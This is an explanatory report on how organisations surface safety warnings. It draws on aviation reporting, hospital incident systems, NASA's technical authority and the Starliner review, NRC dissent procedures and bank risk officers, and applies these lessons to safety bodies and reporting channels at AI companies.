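NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the system's early days. It has received over 2.3 million in all and issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a navigation beacon in the area handled by Chicago's control centre. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it, so a pilot could follow the chart correctly and still fly a pattern the controller didn't expect. As with many compliance constraints, the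 problem became visible only when somebody compared two documents. An FAA office confirmed the error, warned the centre and promised corrected charts by October.

NASA has no authority to correct anything itself, doesn't verify the reports, and can't study them all closely. Some years ago the system's director told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts were then reviewing every report within three days, but NASA fully processed only 20% of them.

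NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. It credits the system with contributing to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, and to the equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision. Both claims are plausible, though NASA is assessing its own programme.

An agency can receive good reports and still discount them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Flying*, an aviation magazine, reports more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes there from October 2021 to December 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)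 had data on repeated close encounters but had not analysed them adequately. Local controllers had also raised concerns about the areas where traffic conflicted, and the FAA, which could have moved the helicopter route, had not acted on their recommendations.

### Which mistakes should go unpunished?

The FAA's four conditions are an example of *just culture*, a rule that protects honest errors and reports from punishment, but not reckless conduct. Punishing everyone would lead people to hide their mistakes, while a promise never to punish anyone would protect a pilot who flew drunk, which few colleagues or passengers would accept.

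The difficult cases lie between an honest slip and recklessness. Suppose a mechanic skips an inspection step because the schedule leaves no time for it and everyone on the shift skips it too. He broke the rule on purpose, so he would fail the FAA's first condition, but punishing him would not change the schedule. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether an equally qualified person in the same situation would probably have done the same. If so, the organisation should examine the situation. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, has argued that who draws the line between honest and punishable errors matters more than where it is drawn, because staff won't report to a manager who decides afterwards which errors were honest.

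Interviews with 15 laboratory workers in *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025) show what can happen without such a rule. Only two worked where managers encouraged reporting. Twelve said that people reported only serious incidents, and described privately weighing each one first. In one laboratory, vials of HIV samples burst and drops went into the eyes of a worker who had not worn goggles. The worker was so afraid of a scolding that a colleague had to argue at length to persuade them to report it and get medical help. A supervisor elsewhere said the team had taken two or three years to stop seeing reports as negative.

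All five aviation workers Vijayan interviewed said the law required a just culture policy. Interviews with twenty people from Vijayan's own network can't establish how the two industries differ in general, but the laboratory workers' reasons for silence closely match those in the larger studies of employees.

Just culture was designed for people who admit mistakes, so it offers less to someone who raises a safety objection. It would protect an engineer who admits that she left the monitoring switched off during a test. A tester who says that a model isn't ready has made no mistake, but her colleagues may think her difficult, and a waiver of punishment doesn't prevent that.

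### Why hospitals collect so many reports and change so little

Hospitals adopted incident reporting from aviation around 2000 and now file far more reports than aviation does. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) counts 804,069 incidents recorded by staff and others from January to March 2026, almost 9,000 a day. Among those with a recorded degree of harm, 94.2% involved low or no physical harm. About 1%, or more than 80 a day, were severe or fatal.

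*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that hospitals copied aviation's reporting forms but not its investigations. Airline safety staff expect a report to be incomplete and often wrong, and treat it as a prompt to find out what happened. Hospitals treated reports as data and built increasingly elaborate categories and charts to analyse them. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on how willing staff are to report errors, which is why Edmondson's better-led hospital units had more recorded errors.

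Several of the differences he describes bear on whether a warning gets through:

| | Airlines and similar industries | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Serious, specific or surprising events | Anything that might relate to safety |
| Who receives it | An independent safety team that reports to the board | Often the reporter's own manager |
| A rising number of reports | Possible noise that could hide important signals | A sign of success |
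| What managers answer for | The improvements they made after an investigation | The number of incidents |

Macrae summed up the problem with incident reporting as "we collect too much and do too little". Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English system he examined. If a ward reports the same kind of fall a hundred times, its staff are good at reporting, but nobody seems to be learning much.

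*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a later report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), compared harm that reviewers had already identified with what hospitals had recorded. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the figures. Of 266 harm events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Investigators had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these 48 and made improvements after 11.

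If those 48 were typical, only about 8% to 12% of harm events led to any improvement. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. Many presumably saw it as an ordinary complication, and this is how departures from a standard become normal. Some complications are unavoidable, so even ideally the share of harm events leading to improvement would be well below 100%.

Other hospitals do better, at least in their records. *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* (Uibu, Põlluste and colleagues, 2023) found improvement actions documented for 83% of 1,973 reports at two hospitals. But a documented action can be as minor as a reminder to be careful. *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management* (Caroccini, Gonçalves and Bohomol, 2026) found that informal guidance stood out among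 the actions aimed at staff in a Brazilian reporting system, even though all the incidents were serious or fatal. Staff may also value a system for reasons that such counts don't measure. In *How do healthcare practitioners use incident data to improve patient safety*, 58 of 61 Japanese hospital workers said that reporting led to improvements or learning, and many said it got their teams to share information.

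In the 2025 survey of health service staff in England, just over half did not express confidence that their organisation would address a concern they raised, Patient Safety Learning reports. That share has hardly changed in five years.

### United Airlines flight 173

Some warnings need action before an analyst could read a report. On 28 December 1978 the crew of United Airlines flight 173 were about to land at Portland, Oregon, when they heard a loud thump as the wheels came down, and a light that should have confirmed the wheels were locked did not come on. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew investigated and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. When he proposed to stay up for another 15 minutes, the flight engineer said this would "really run us low on fuel here". The first officer also asked about the fuel, but neither told the captain they had to land at once.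 The engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed about six miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

The engineer gave the warning directly to the captain, who was sitting within arm's reach, with no layers of management between them. The warning failed because the engineer phrased it as information and left the captain, who was absorbed in another problem, to work out what it meant. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed mainly the captain, but also blamed the other two crew members for either not fully grasping how little fuel remained or not getting their concern across. It recommended that airlines train captains to use their crews' knowledge and train other crew members to be assertive.

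NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a training programme in 1981 that other airlines copied. This training, which became known as *crew resource management*, teaches captains to invite challenges and the rest of the crew to make them in stages. A first officer might begin by asking about the fuel. If that doesn't work, she states the danger and proposes an action, such as "We have five minutes of fuel and need to turn for the runway now." As a last resort, she takes control of the aircraft. The stages give her something more forceful than a hint to try before she takes control, and the captain should recognise what she is doing because he has had the same training. The confidential reports helped here too, because NASA's researchers used them in their work on crew resource management (NASA, 2021).

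Evaluations have generally found that the training improves behaviour, but they provide little evidence about its effect on accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 of them in 2001. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators or in flight, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had made flying safer. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined the results of 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but too little evidence to judge the effect on accidents. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who helped to develop the training, reported that a small minority of pilots rejected it and that its effects on attitudes faded without refresher courses.

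Researchers may never be able to show that the training prevents crashes, because airliners crash so rarely. Suppose one flight in a million crashes without the training, and the training halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 46 million flights by trained crews and as many by untrained crews. Airlines also introduced better warning systems, simulators and engines during the same decades, which makes the effect of the training harder to isolate. We can be fairly confident that the training gets junior crew members to speak up, and it is reasonable to believe that this saves lives, but nobody has measured how many.

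### Nurses who could stop a doctor

Hospital infections are common enough to count. In a project that began in 2003, Peter Pronovost and colleagues tried to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins, in intensive-care units across Michigan. Doctors were to follow five practices:

- wash their hands;
- cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers;
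- clean the skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant;
- avoid the vein in the groin where possible;
- remove lines that patients no longer needed.

The doctors already knew all of this. Unusually, a nurse or other colleague with a checklist watched the insertion and could stop the doctor if he missed a step, except in an emergency.

The results, published in 2006, covered 103 units. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate a reduction of about 66%. These results are impressive, but the project had no comparison group and changed many things at once. Hospitals put the supplies in one cart, teams discussed each day whether a patient still needed the line, and units received regular reports of their own infection rates. Nobody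 can tell from the data how much the nurses' right to intervene contributed.

England then tried to reproduce the project in a programme called Matching Michigan. Groups of units joined at different times, so researchers could compare units that had started with those still waiting. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that the rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 infections per 1,000 patient-days with a line. The programme may not have caused this decline, because it did not speed up after units received the training, and rates were also falling in units that had not yet begun.

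Much of the English improvement must therefore have had other causes, such as earlier national campaigns against hospital infections. Some of Michigan's improvement may have too. The waiting units may also have heard about the methods and started early, in which case the comparison understates the programme's effect. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who observed English units during the programme, found that it had transformed practice in very few of them. Many staff saw it as imposed from above or thought they were already using its methods.

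### A checklist that worked in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist gives everyone in an operating theatre a scheduled moment to speak. It has 19 items, and the team pauses three times to go through them: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Members introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what worries them about the case. A nurse who mentions a missing instrument then isn't interrupting anyone or implying that the surgeon is careless, so several of the unspoken rules that keep employees quiet no longer apply.

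Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, Manila and New Delhi, and published the results in 2009. David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study from Ontario in 2014.

| | Haynes, 8 hospitals | Urbach, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
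| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

The checklist may still have helped in Ontario, where the margin of error ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. But the result rules out a halving of deaths like the one Haynes reported. Ontario's patients were safer to begin with, so they had less to gain than patients in some of the eight hospitals. Both studies also compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, without random assignment, and chance or other changes can more easily distort a small study of that kind.

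A third possibility is that many Ontario teams filled in the checklist without holding the conversation. The province had begun to require hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported nearly perfect compliance. Such figures can be badly wrong. Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance, and found that teams carried out an average of four of the 13 checks due before the first cut.

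A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals supports the view that the checklist can work when teams use it. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced it to one surgical specialty after another in random order, and reported in 2015 that the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The evidence as a whole suggests that patients benefit from the conversation among staff rather than from a signature on a form, although no trial has compared the two directly.

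### What makes a right to stop usable

In principle, almost any employee may object to almost anything. In Michigan, the nurse also had a written list of steps that the doctors had accepted beforehand, so she only had to point out that a doctor had missed one. She didn't have to prove that this patient would get an infection, which would have been impossible. A list like this puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to proceed. It works best for dangers that somebody has foreseen and written down, and someone who thinks a model seems slightly off has no such list to point to.

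A worker also needs to believe that her superiors will take her side. Part of the evidence is Barzallo Salazar's experiment, in which medical students challenged an encouraging surgeon far more often than a discouraging one. Whether a reporting system works also seems to depend on whether someone has to reply. When NASA told Los Angeles airport in 2023 that pilots could misread its taxiway markings, an airport representative answered that the markings met the standard but the airport would enlarge and move a painted X. Staff at an English hospital who get no reply have good reason not to spend time filing reports.

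A right to stop work is much easier to defend when stopping costs little. Suppose that missing a step raises the chance of an infection by half a percentage point, and that an infection does $40,000 of harm. Stopping the doctor is then worth $200, which is well above the cost of a five-minute delay. Delaying a product launch can cost millions, and no company is likely to let any one of several thousand employees block one indefinitely. But it could let any of them hold a launch for a day to get the independent second opinion described earlier. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts applies the same principle to tests, which cost much less to interrupt than launches.

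### Confidential reporting for AI

Governments, companies and non-profit groups have built several channels for reporting problems with AI. They differ most in who receives the report.

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, public since 2020 | Anyone, mostly on the basis of news coverage | Editors at a non-profit project, who publish it |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, launched in 2024 | Organisations that have had a security incident | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which shares anonymised details with members |
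| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Large AI developers | Other developers that signed |
| OpenAI's hotline, announced in 2024 | Employees and contractors, anonymously if they wish | The company |
| European AI Office's channel, opened in 2025 | People who work for or with AI providers | The regulator |

None of these channels is well suited to an employee who sees a near miss inside an AI company. The AI Incident Database was inspired partly by aviation, but it mostly records harm that is already public. MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum deal with organisations, so a warning has to get past the company's managers before anyone else can learn from it. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy, like OpenAI's hotline, let staff report suspected breaches anonymously, but only to the company itself. The European channel protects people's identities with encryption, but it collects evidence for the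 body that punishes violations, an arrangement the FAA abandoned in 1975. Enforcement needs such a channel, as well as laws that oblige companies to report serious incidents, but engineers may hesitate to report their own mistakes through it.

A closer copy of NASA's system would need an operator with technical staff and no power to punish, and AI has some obstacles that aviation lacks. Pilots value the FAA's offer to waive penalties for those who report because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and mostly fear their employers, so a regulator's waiver would be worth little to them. NASA's scheme also hides reporters' identities from their employers, which is possible because thousands of crews fly the same aircraft on the same routes. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and perhaps a dozen people saw a particular test. Even with every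 name removed, a report of that test could identify the company to any competitor and the author to her manager.

The operator could hold such reports until it had similar ones from two or three companies, then publish them together. That would protect the engineers better, but companies that hadn't yet had the problem would hear about it later.

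## Do independent safety staff and formal dissent help?

Confidential reports and a right to stop both leave the management chain unchanged. Organisations that run highly hazardous operations often add a second route for warnings to reach the top, bypassing the managers who control the schedule. The staff of an *independent safety function* have a budget, careers and a reporting line that do not depend on those managers. An engineer who can't persuade her project manager can take her objection to the safety staff, who can take it to senior executives or the board.

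Suppose a warning has to pass through four managers, each of whom passes it on intact 70% of the time. It reaches the top about 24% of the time. A safety office with only two equally reliable hand-offs would deliver it 49% of the time. With both routes open, at least one version would arrive 61% of the time, provided the routes fail independently. They often won't, because both begin with the same engineer. If she speaks up only half the time, the figure drops to 31%. Safety staff who get all their information from the project's own reports will also repeat its mistakes.

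### Five conditions, and how each can be hollow

| What safety staff need | How they can have it in name only |
|---|---|
| A budget that project managers don't control | The money pays for a few people, who must ask the project for data and test equipment |
| Appointment by someone outside the project | The chief executive who wants the launch appoints them and can replace them |
| Pay and promotion that don't depend on the schedule | They own shares whose value depends on the launch, or expect their next job to be in the project |
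| Direct access to the board | Executives set the agenda and sit in the room while they speak |
| Power to block a release | Nobody has to tell them about a release, or using the power once would end their careers |

The Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA had authority over certification, but Boeing set their pay. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board could block a release only if someone brought it the model.

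Companies are least willing to give safety staff the power to block a release, but access to the board may be worth nearly as much. Once safety staff have put an objection to the directors in their own words, the directors can't later say they didn't know about it.

### NASA's technical authority

The board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia recommended an independent technical authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that design, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint for six flights in a row on the booster project he managed.

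NASA first gave technical authority to "warrant holders" outside its projects (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*). It later moved to a system with separate chains of authority through its engineering, safety and medical organisations. Under its current governance policy (NASA, 2023), the agency appoints and funds these technical authorities separately from the projects. Before a manager accepts a safety risk, the relevant authorities and the people who will bear the risk, such as astronauts, must formally agree that it is acceptable.

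Requiring several authorities to agree makes an objection to a sound decision more likely. If three authorities each independently objected to 20% of sound decisions, about half of all sound decisions would meet at least one objection. NASA limits this problem by confining each authority to its own subject.

Any individual, however junior, can also file a *formal dissent* against a decision. It is meant for serious cases. Under the earlier rules in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the objection needed a sound rationale and had to be important enough for higher management to review, and the person had to ask for the formal process. Hyde and colleagues describe what happens next:

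1. The dissenter notifies the technical authority for her subject.
2. Both sides agree on what exactly they disagree about.
3. Each side sets out its view of the risks and consequences.
4. They identify the specific points in dispute, and managers at that level decide.
5. If she still disagrees, she can take the case to the next level, and eventually to the head of NASA.

At the Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineering chain has eight levels from a project's lead systems engineer to the NASA Administrator. Being summarized at each level would normally ruin a warning, but a dissenter at Goddard keeps control of her own argument, and the technical authority has to help her present it.

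The formal dissent process requires a well-supported argument, which is difficult for someone whose complaint is that the data don't exist. Rodney Rocha was in that position when he asked for pictures of Columbia's wing. The process also requires that there already be a decision to object to. An engineer with a half-formed doubt has to rely on informal discussion. The Goddard presentation classes a disagreement that festers without a formal filing as "churn".

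### Starliner

The best recent test of these arrangements began on 5 June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule launched with its first crew, the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the International Space Station, five of its thrusters failed and it temporarily could not move forward. The crew and mission control recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. The astronauts had expected to stay for about eight days, but NASA and Boeing spent eleven weeks discussing whether the capsule could bring them home.

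Boeing promised publicly and privately that its Starliner capsule could bring the astronauts home safely, according to Fortune (2024). Ground tests suggested that heat had made a Teflon part swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but engineers couldn't predict how much use the thrusters could withstand on the return flight.

*NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2024) reports that on 24 August NASA polled twelve of its officials and organisations, including the three technical authorities, and all of them favoured bringing Starliner home without its crew. NASA cited the uncertainty and a "lack of expert concurrence". It required Boeing to show that the capsule was safe, which Boeing hadn't done. NASA should have required the same proof of safety on the night before Challenger's launch. Starliner landed without its crew on 7 September, and the astronauts returned the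 following March in a SpaceX capsule.

The formal dissent process may have had little to do with this. NASA planned to hear any formal dissents at the August review. Ten days before the decision, amid rumours that people had already filed some, officials said there was not yet anything to dissent from. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, told reporters he was "very hyper-focused" on combating silence in the organisation. Wayne Hale, the former shuttle manager who had tried to get images of Columbia, had expected more disagreement in the vote. Perhaps the evidence was clear by then, or perhaps social pressure favoured caution this time, and people who had wanted to fly the crew home went along once they saw which way the vote was going.

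In February 2026 NASA released a 312-page investigation, drawing on 66 interviews, that described problems in how people debated the safety of the Starliner capsule. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) covers it in detail. Some people felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe. Interviewees thought some NASA programme managers and Boeing staff presented data so optimistically that it amounted to lobbying, and one compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". People yelled in meetings and berated safety engineers with their microphones muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. At a briefing in September 2024, the manager of NASA's commercial crew programme had called the meetings tense but not heated.

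Investigators also described years of schedule pressure. During the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch for 41 months. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). A launch that is always a few months away discourages repairs that would take longer. The report's executive summary, quoted in SpaceQ (2026), similarly says that being so close to launch for so long had restricted the effort to reduce risk.

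The technical authorities did not prevent the launch, which was the more questionable decision. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had suggested that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. Its rules should have required the technical authorities to agree, so either they agreed or the rules didn't work as intended. The investigators identified a root cause that may explain this. NASA had bought Starliner largely as a service, and its "hands-off approach" left it without enough data and knowledge of the spacecraft to judge it.

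A formal declaration of a mishap during the mission would have put the safety office in charge of the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA made no such declaration until 2026, although the costs were more than 100 times the $2 million threshold for its most serious category of mishap. Isaacman attributed the delay to concern for the programme's reputation. The safety staff were independent, but they couldn't take over the investigation until somebody else declared a mishap.

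NASA's outside safety panel now says that the missing declaration left it unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions. A year earlier, the same panel had commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). The good outcome had probably made the process look better than it was.

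NASA's requirement for experts to agree seems to have helped more than its dissent procedure. People who found it miserable to argue in meetings didn't have to win the argument, because withholding their agreement was enough. We can't be sure they would have held out if SpaceX couldn't have brought the astronauts home. Having another way home made it easier to be cautious, much as OpenAI's tested fallback model would have done for GPT-4o.

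### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two procedures for staff who disagree with it. *Nonconcurrence* applies while a position is still under review, and a *differing professional opinion* applies once the agency has adopted one. Under the longstanding rules for differing opinions, an employee files a written objection, which a small panel examines. One panel member comes from a list the employee proposes. The head of the relevant office then decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official.

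Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a formal dissent in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed for, and that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed they could withstand the shaking. The panel and the head of the office that regulates reactors disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. Peck may have been wrong, but the official who decided his case was reviewing his own organisation's position, which makes the NRC's second route less separate than NASA's.

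*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The low number could mean that colleagues settle most disagreements informally, which the agency encourages, or that people don't think filing is worth the trouble. The number of filings doesn't show which explanation is right, just as the number of drug errors couldn't show which hospital unit was safest. Even the share of filers who win would be hard to interpret, since managers may accept the strongest objections before anyone files.

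The NRC's dissent procedures have been under pressure since the government told the agency to work faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set fixed deadlines, including 18 months for applications to build and operate a reactor (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). That summer the agency was preparing for a rush of applications with fewer staff (Nuclear News, *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"*, 2025). Congress had also told it to keep any delay caused by a dissent proportionate to the safety significance of the issue.

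In March 2026 the NRC shortened its targets sharply:

| | Earlier time | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconcurrence | 59 business days | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 business days, which it did not always meet | 11 to 21 |

Staff who review a dissent now work on it full-time until they finish. Previously, they fitted it around their normal jobs. The agency first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, then uses a screening tool to rank the dissent by its importance to safety. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said many past disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

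A fast answer can help a dissenter, because one that arrives after the plant has started up is of little use. The old target of 135 business days is about a third of an 18-month licensing review. In two trials of the new nonconcurrence process, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days.

The screening is more worrying. The filer and her managers often disagree about how much an issue matters for safety, yet the tool ranks its importance before anyone has studied it closely. A ranking that is too low sends a serious objection down the short path. Two quick trials can't show how often this will happen. The NRC could find out by having an outside panel reopen a sample of the lowest-ranked dissents.

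### Did banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Aircraft and reactors fail too rarely for anyone to compare organisations that have independent safety staff with those that don't, but banks lose money often enough to allow such a comparison. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies. The index covered whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

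Their main outcome was *tail risk*, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days of the year. Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next. In a 2010 draft by Ellul and Yerramilli covering the 74 largest listed companies, those with high scores had also held fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis.

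A cautious bank might both hire a strong risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer would not be the cause of the lower risk. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in caution between banks. They also used a statistical method to account for the possibility that a bank's past risk shaped its later controls. Neither step rules out the possibility that a new chief executive made the bank more cautious and promoted the risk officer in the same year. Only random assignment would rule that out, and banks will not choose their risk officers at random.

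Other research on banks is mixed. *Risk governance* found that banks whose boards adopted formal limits on the risk they would accept performed better, and it also linked these practices to tail risk. But Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still benefit a bank by helping it take the right amount of risk, which may be more than before. That aim is reasonable when shareholders bear the losses, but less reassuring when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

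Ellul and Yerramilli's index scores banks partly on the risk officer's status, whereas the Columbia investigators wanted independence. A risk officer among the five best-paid executives has high status but is hardly detached from the bank's fortunes. The study is therefore better evidence for giving safety staff rank than for isolating them.

### Independent safety bodies at AI companies

Large AI developers have several internal safety bodies, and the White House Accord commits six companies to form internal safety teams by the end of 2026. Few of the existing bodies meet all five conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fails the conditions on appointment and power to block, because the chief executive chooses its members and can decide without them.

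The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is stronger. Sam Altman was a member when the company created it in May 2024 but left that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee can delay a release, but its directors work part-time and depend on managers for information. A small technical staff of its own would probably help the committee more than any further powers.

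Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 provided for a *responsible scaling officer*, who approves training and release decisions under the policy and tells the board about serious breaches. The company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He would score well on the bank index, because he understands the models and nobody in the company could easily ignore him. He would score badly on the Columbia investigators' test, because he helps to lead the research that he might have to stop and, as a founder, presumably has a large financial stake in the company.

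Campos and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement, with a named owner for each risk, board oversight of how senior managers handle risk, and an audit function insulated from peer pressure. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that AI developers need internal auditors who report to the board rather than management. These auditors would check whether the company's safety procedures worked and hear employees' concerns. Schuett acknowledged that executives can capture auditors and that audits add friction.

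An auditor might have caught the weakness behind the Hugging Face break-in by comparing a list of current tests with a list of monitored ones. The hacking tests were missing from the second list, and an auditor could have noticed that without judging how dangerous any model was.

The most disputed recent change involves OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly saw this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

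OpenAI denied the main claim the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that responsibility lies with several senior people, so they differ mainly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

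The reporting line matters more for a warning than the name does. Specialists who report to a head of safety can raise concerns without going through the product managers. This part of the arrangement looks sound if Jain also controls their budgets and promotions, but OpenAI has not said whether that is the case. Two specialists could each miss a problem that sits between their areas, as seems to have happened with the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI still delayed Astra in August, so the reorganisation did not stop it from acting on a danger it had measured.

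### Can safety staff be too independent?

Safety staff who work outside a project may soon know too little about it. Engineers may also keep details from them, as one of Martelaro's interviewees complained. NASA had this problem on a larger scale with Starliner, because it had the authority to reject the capsule but didn't know enough about how Boeing had built it.

Independence can also make safety staff's warnings less credible. If a safety officer gains nothing from a launch but takes the blame for an accident, a manager will expect her to object and will discount what she says, as in the Crawford and Sobel model. She can avoid this by giving him evidence he can check himself, or by having a record of approving launches that turned out well.

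Embedding safety staff in the project brings the opposite problem. Someone who works closely with the team is likely to accept each small departure from the standard along with everyone else. NASA tries to combine embedding with independence. A project's lead systems engineer is its first technical authority and works on it every day, but draws that authority from the engineering organisation. NASA reviewed the arrangement in 2018 and kept its independent funding, but asked its finance chief to identify the "minimum core" of posts that needed it (NASA, 2018).

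The arrangement still needs enough experts. According to SpaceQ, NASA's safety panel warned in its 2025 report that budget cuts would reduce the agency's staff to the smallest number since 1960, and that the agency was losing the technical oversight it needed. AI companies can afford experts, but expertise in AI goes out of date faster. A safety specialist who has not trained a model for two years may no longer know where its problems are likely to be. Companies could rotate researchers through the safety team for a year or two, as long as the managers whose decisions they challenged don't decide what job they return to.

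Safety staff also keep up with the technical work by running tests themselves. In the summer of 2024, engineers at NASA's White Sands facility fired a thruster like Starliner's, took it apart and found swollen Teflon inside. This gave NASA its own reason to doubt Boeing's assurances.

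## Do whistleblower laws and outside auditors help?

NASA's dissent process ends with the head of NASA, and an objection inside an AI company can go no higher than the board. If those people reject a warning, or if they caused the problem, only an outsider can act on the warning. An engineer can take it to a regulator, and whistleblower laws limit what her employer may do to her afterwards. An outside auditor can also look for problems without waiting for anyone to report them.

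The possibility of outside scrutiny should also change how managers treat internal warnings. Suppose fixing a problem costs $2 million, but ignoring it costs $50 million if an engineer reports it and a regulator confirms it. A manager who puts the chance of that above 4% should pay for the fix. Some evidence of this effect comes from accounting. Jaron Wilde reported in 2017 that companies facing whistleblower complaints were less likely than similar companies to misstate their accounts for at least two years afterwards. However, all of those companies had already faced a complaint, so the study doesn't show how the mere possibility of one affects companies.

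### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that the company's Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut was not refuelling its Unit 1 reactor as its licence assumed. Workers routinely moved all the hot fuel into a storage pool at once, although the safety analysis was based on moving about a third. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later amended the licence to allow full transfers, so the practice may not have been very dangerous, but it broke a compliance rule until then.

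An NRC investigation record, with employees' names removed, describes an engineer who raised the spent-fuel issue. He wrote to Eric DeBarba, a senior manager, that he was dissatisfied with the company's responses and might "take definitive action, possibly with the NRC". Even after this warning, managers did not satisfy him. He later wrote that a company task force was not addressing his concerns, and then went to the company's own programme for safety concerns and to the NRC.

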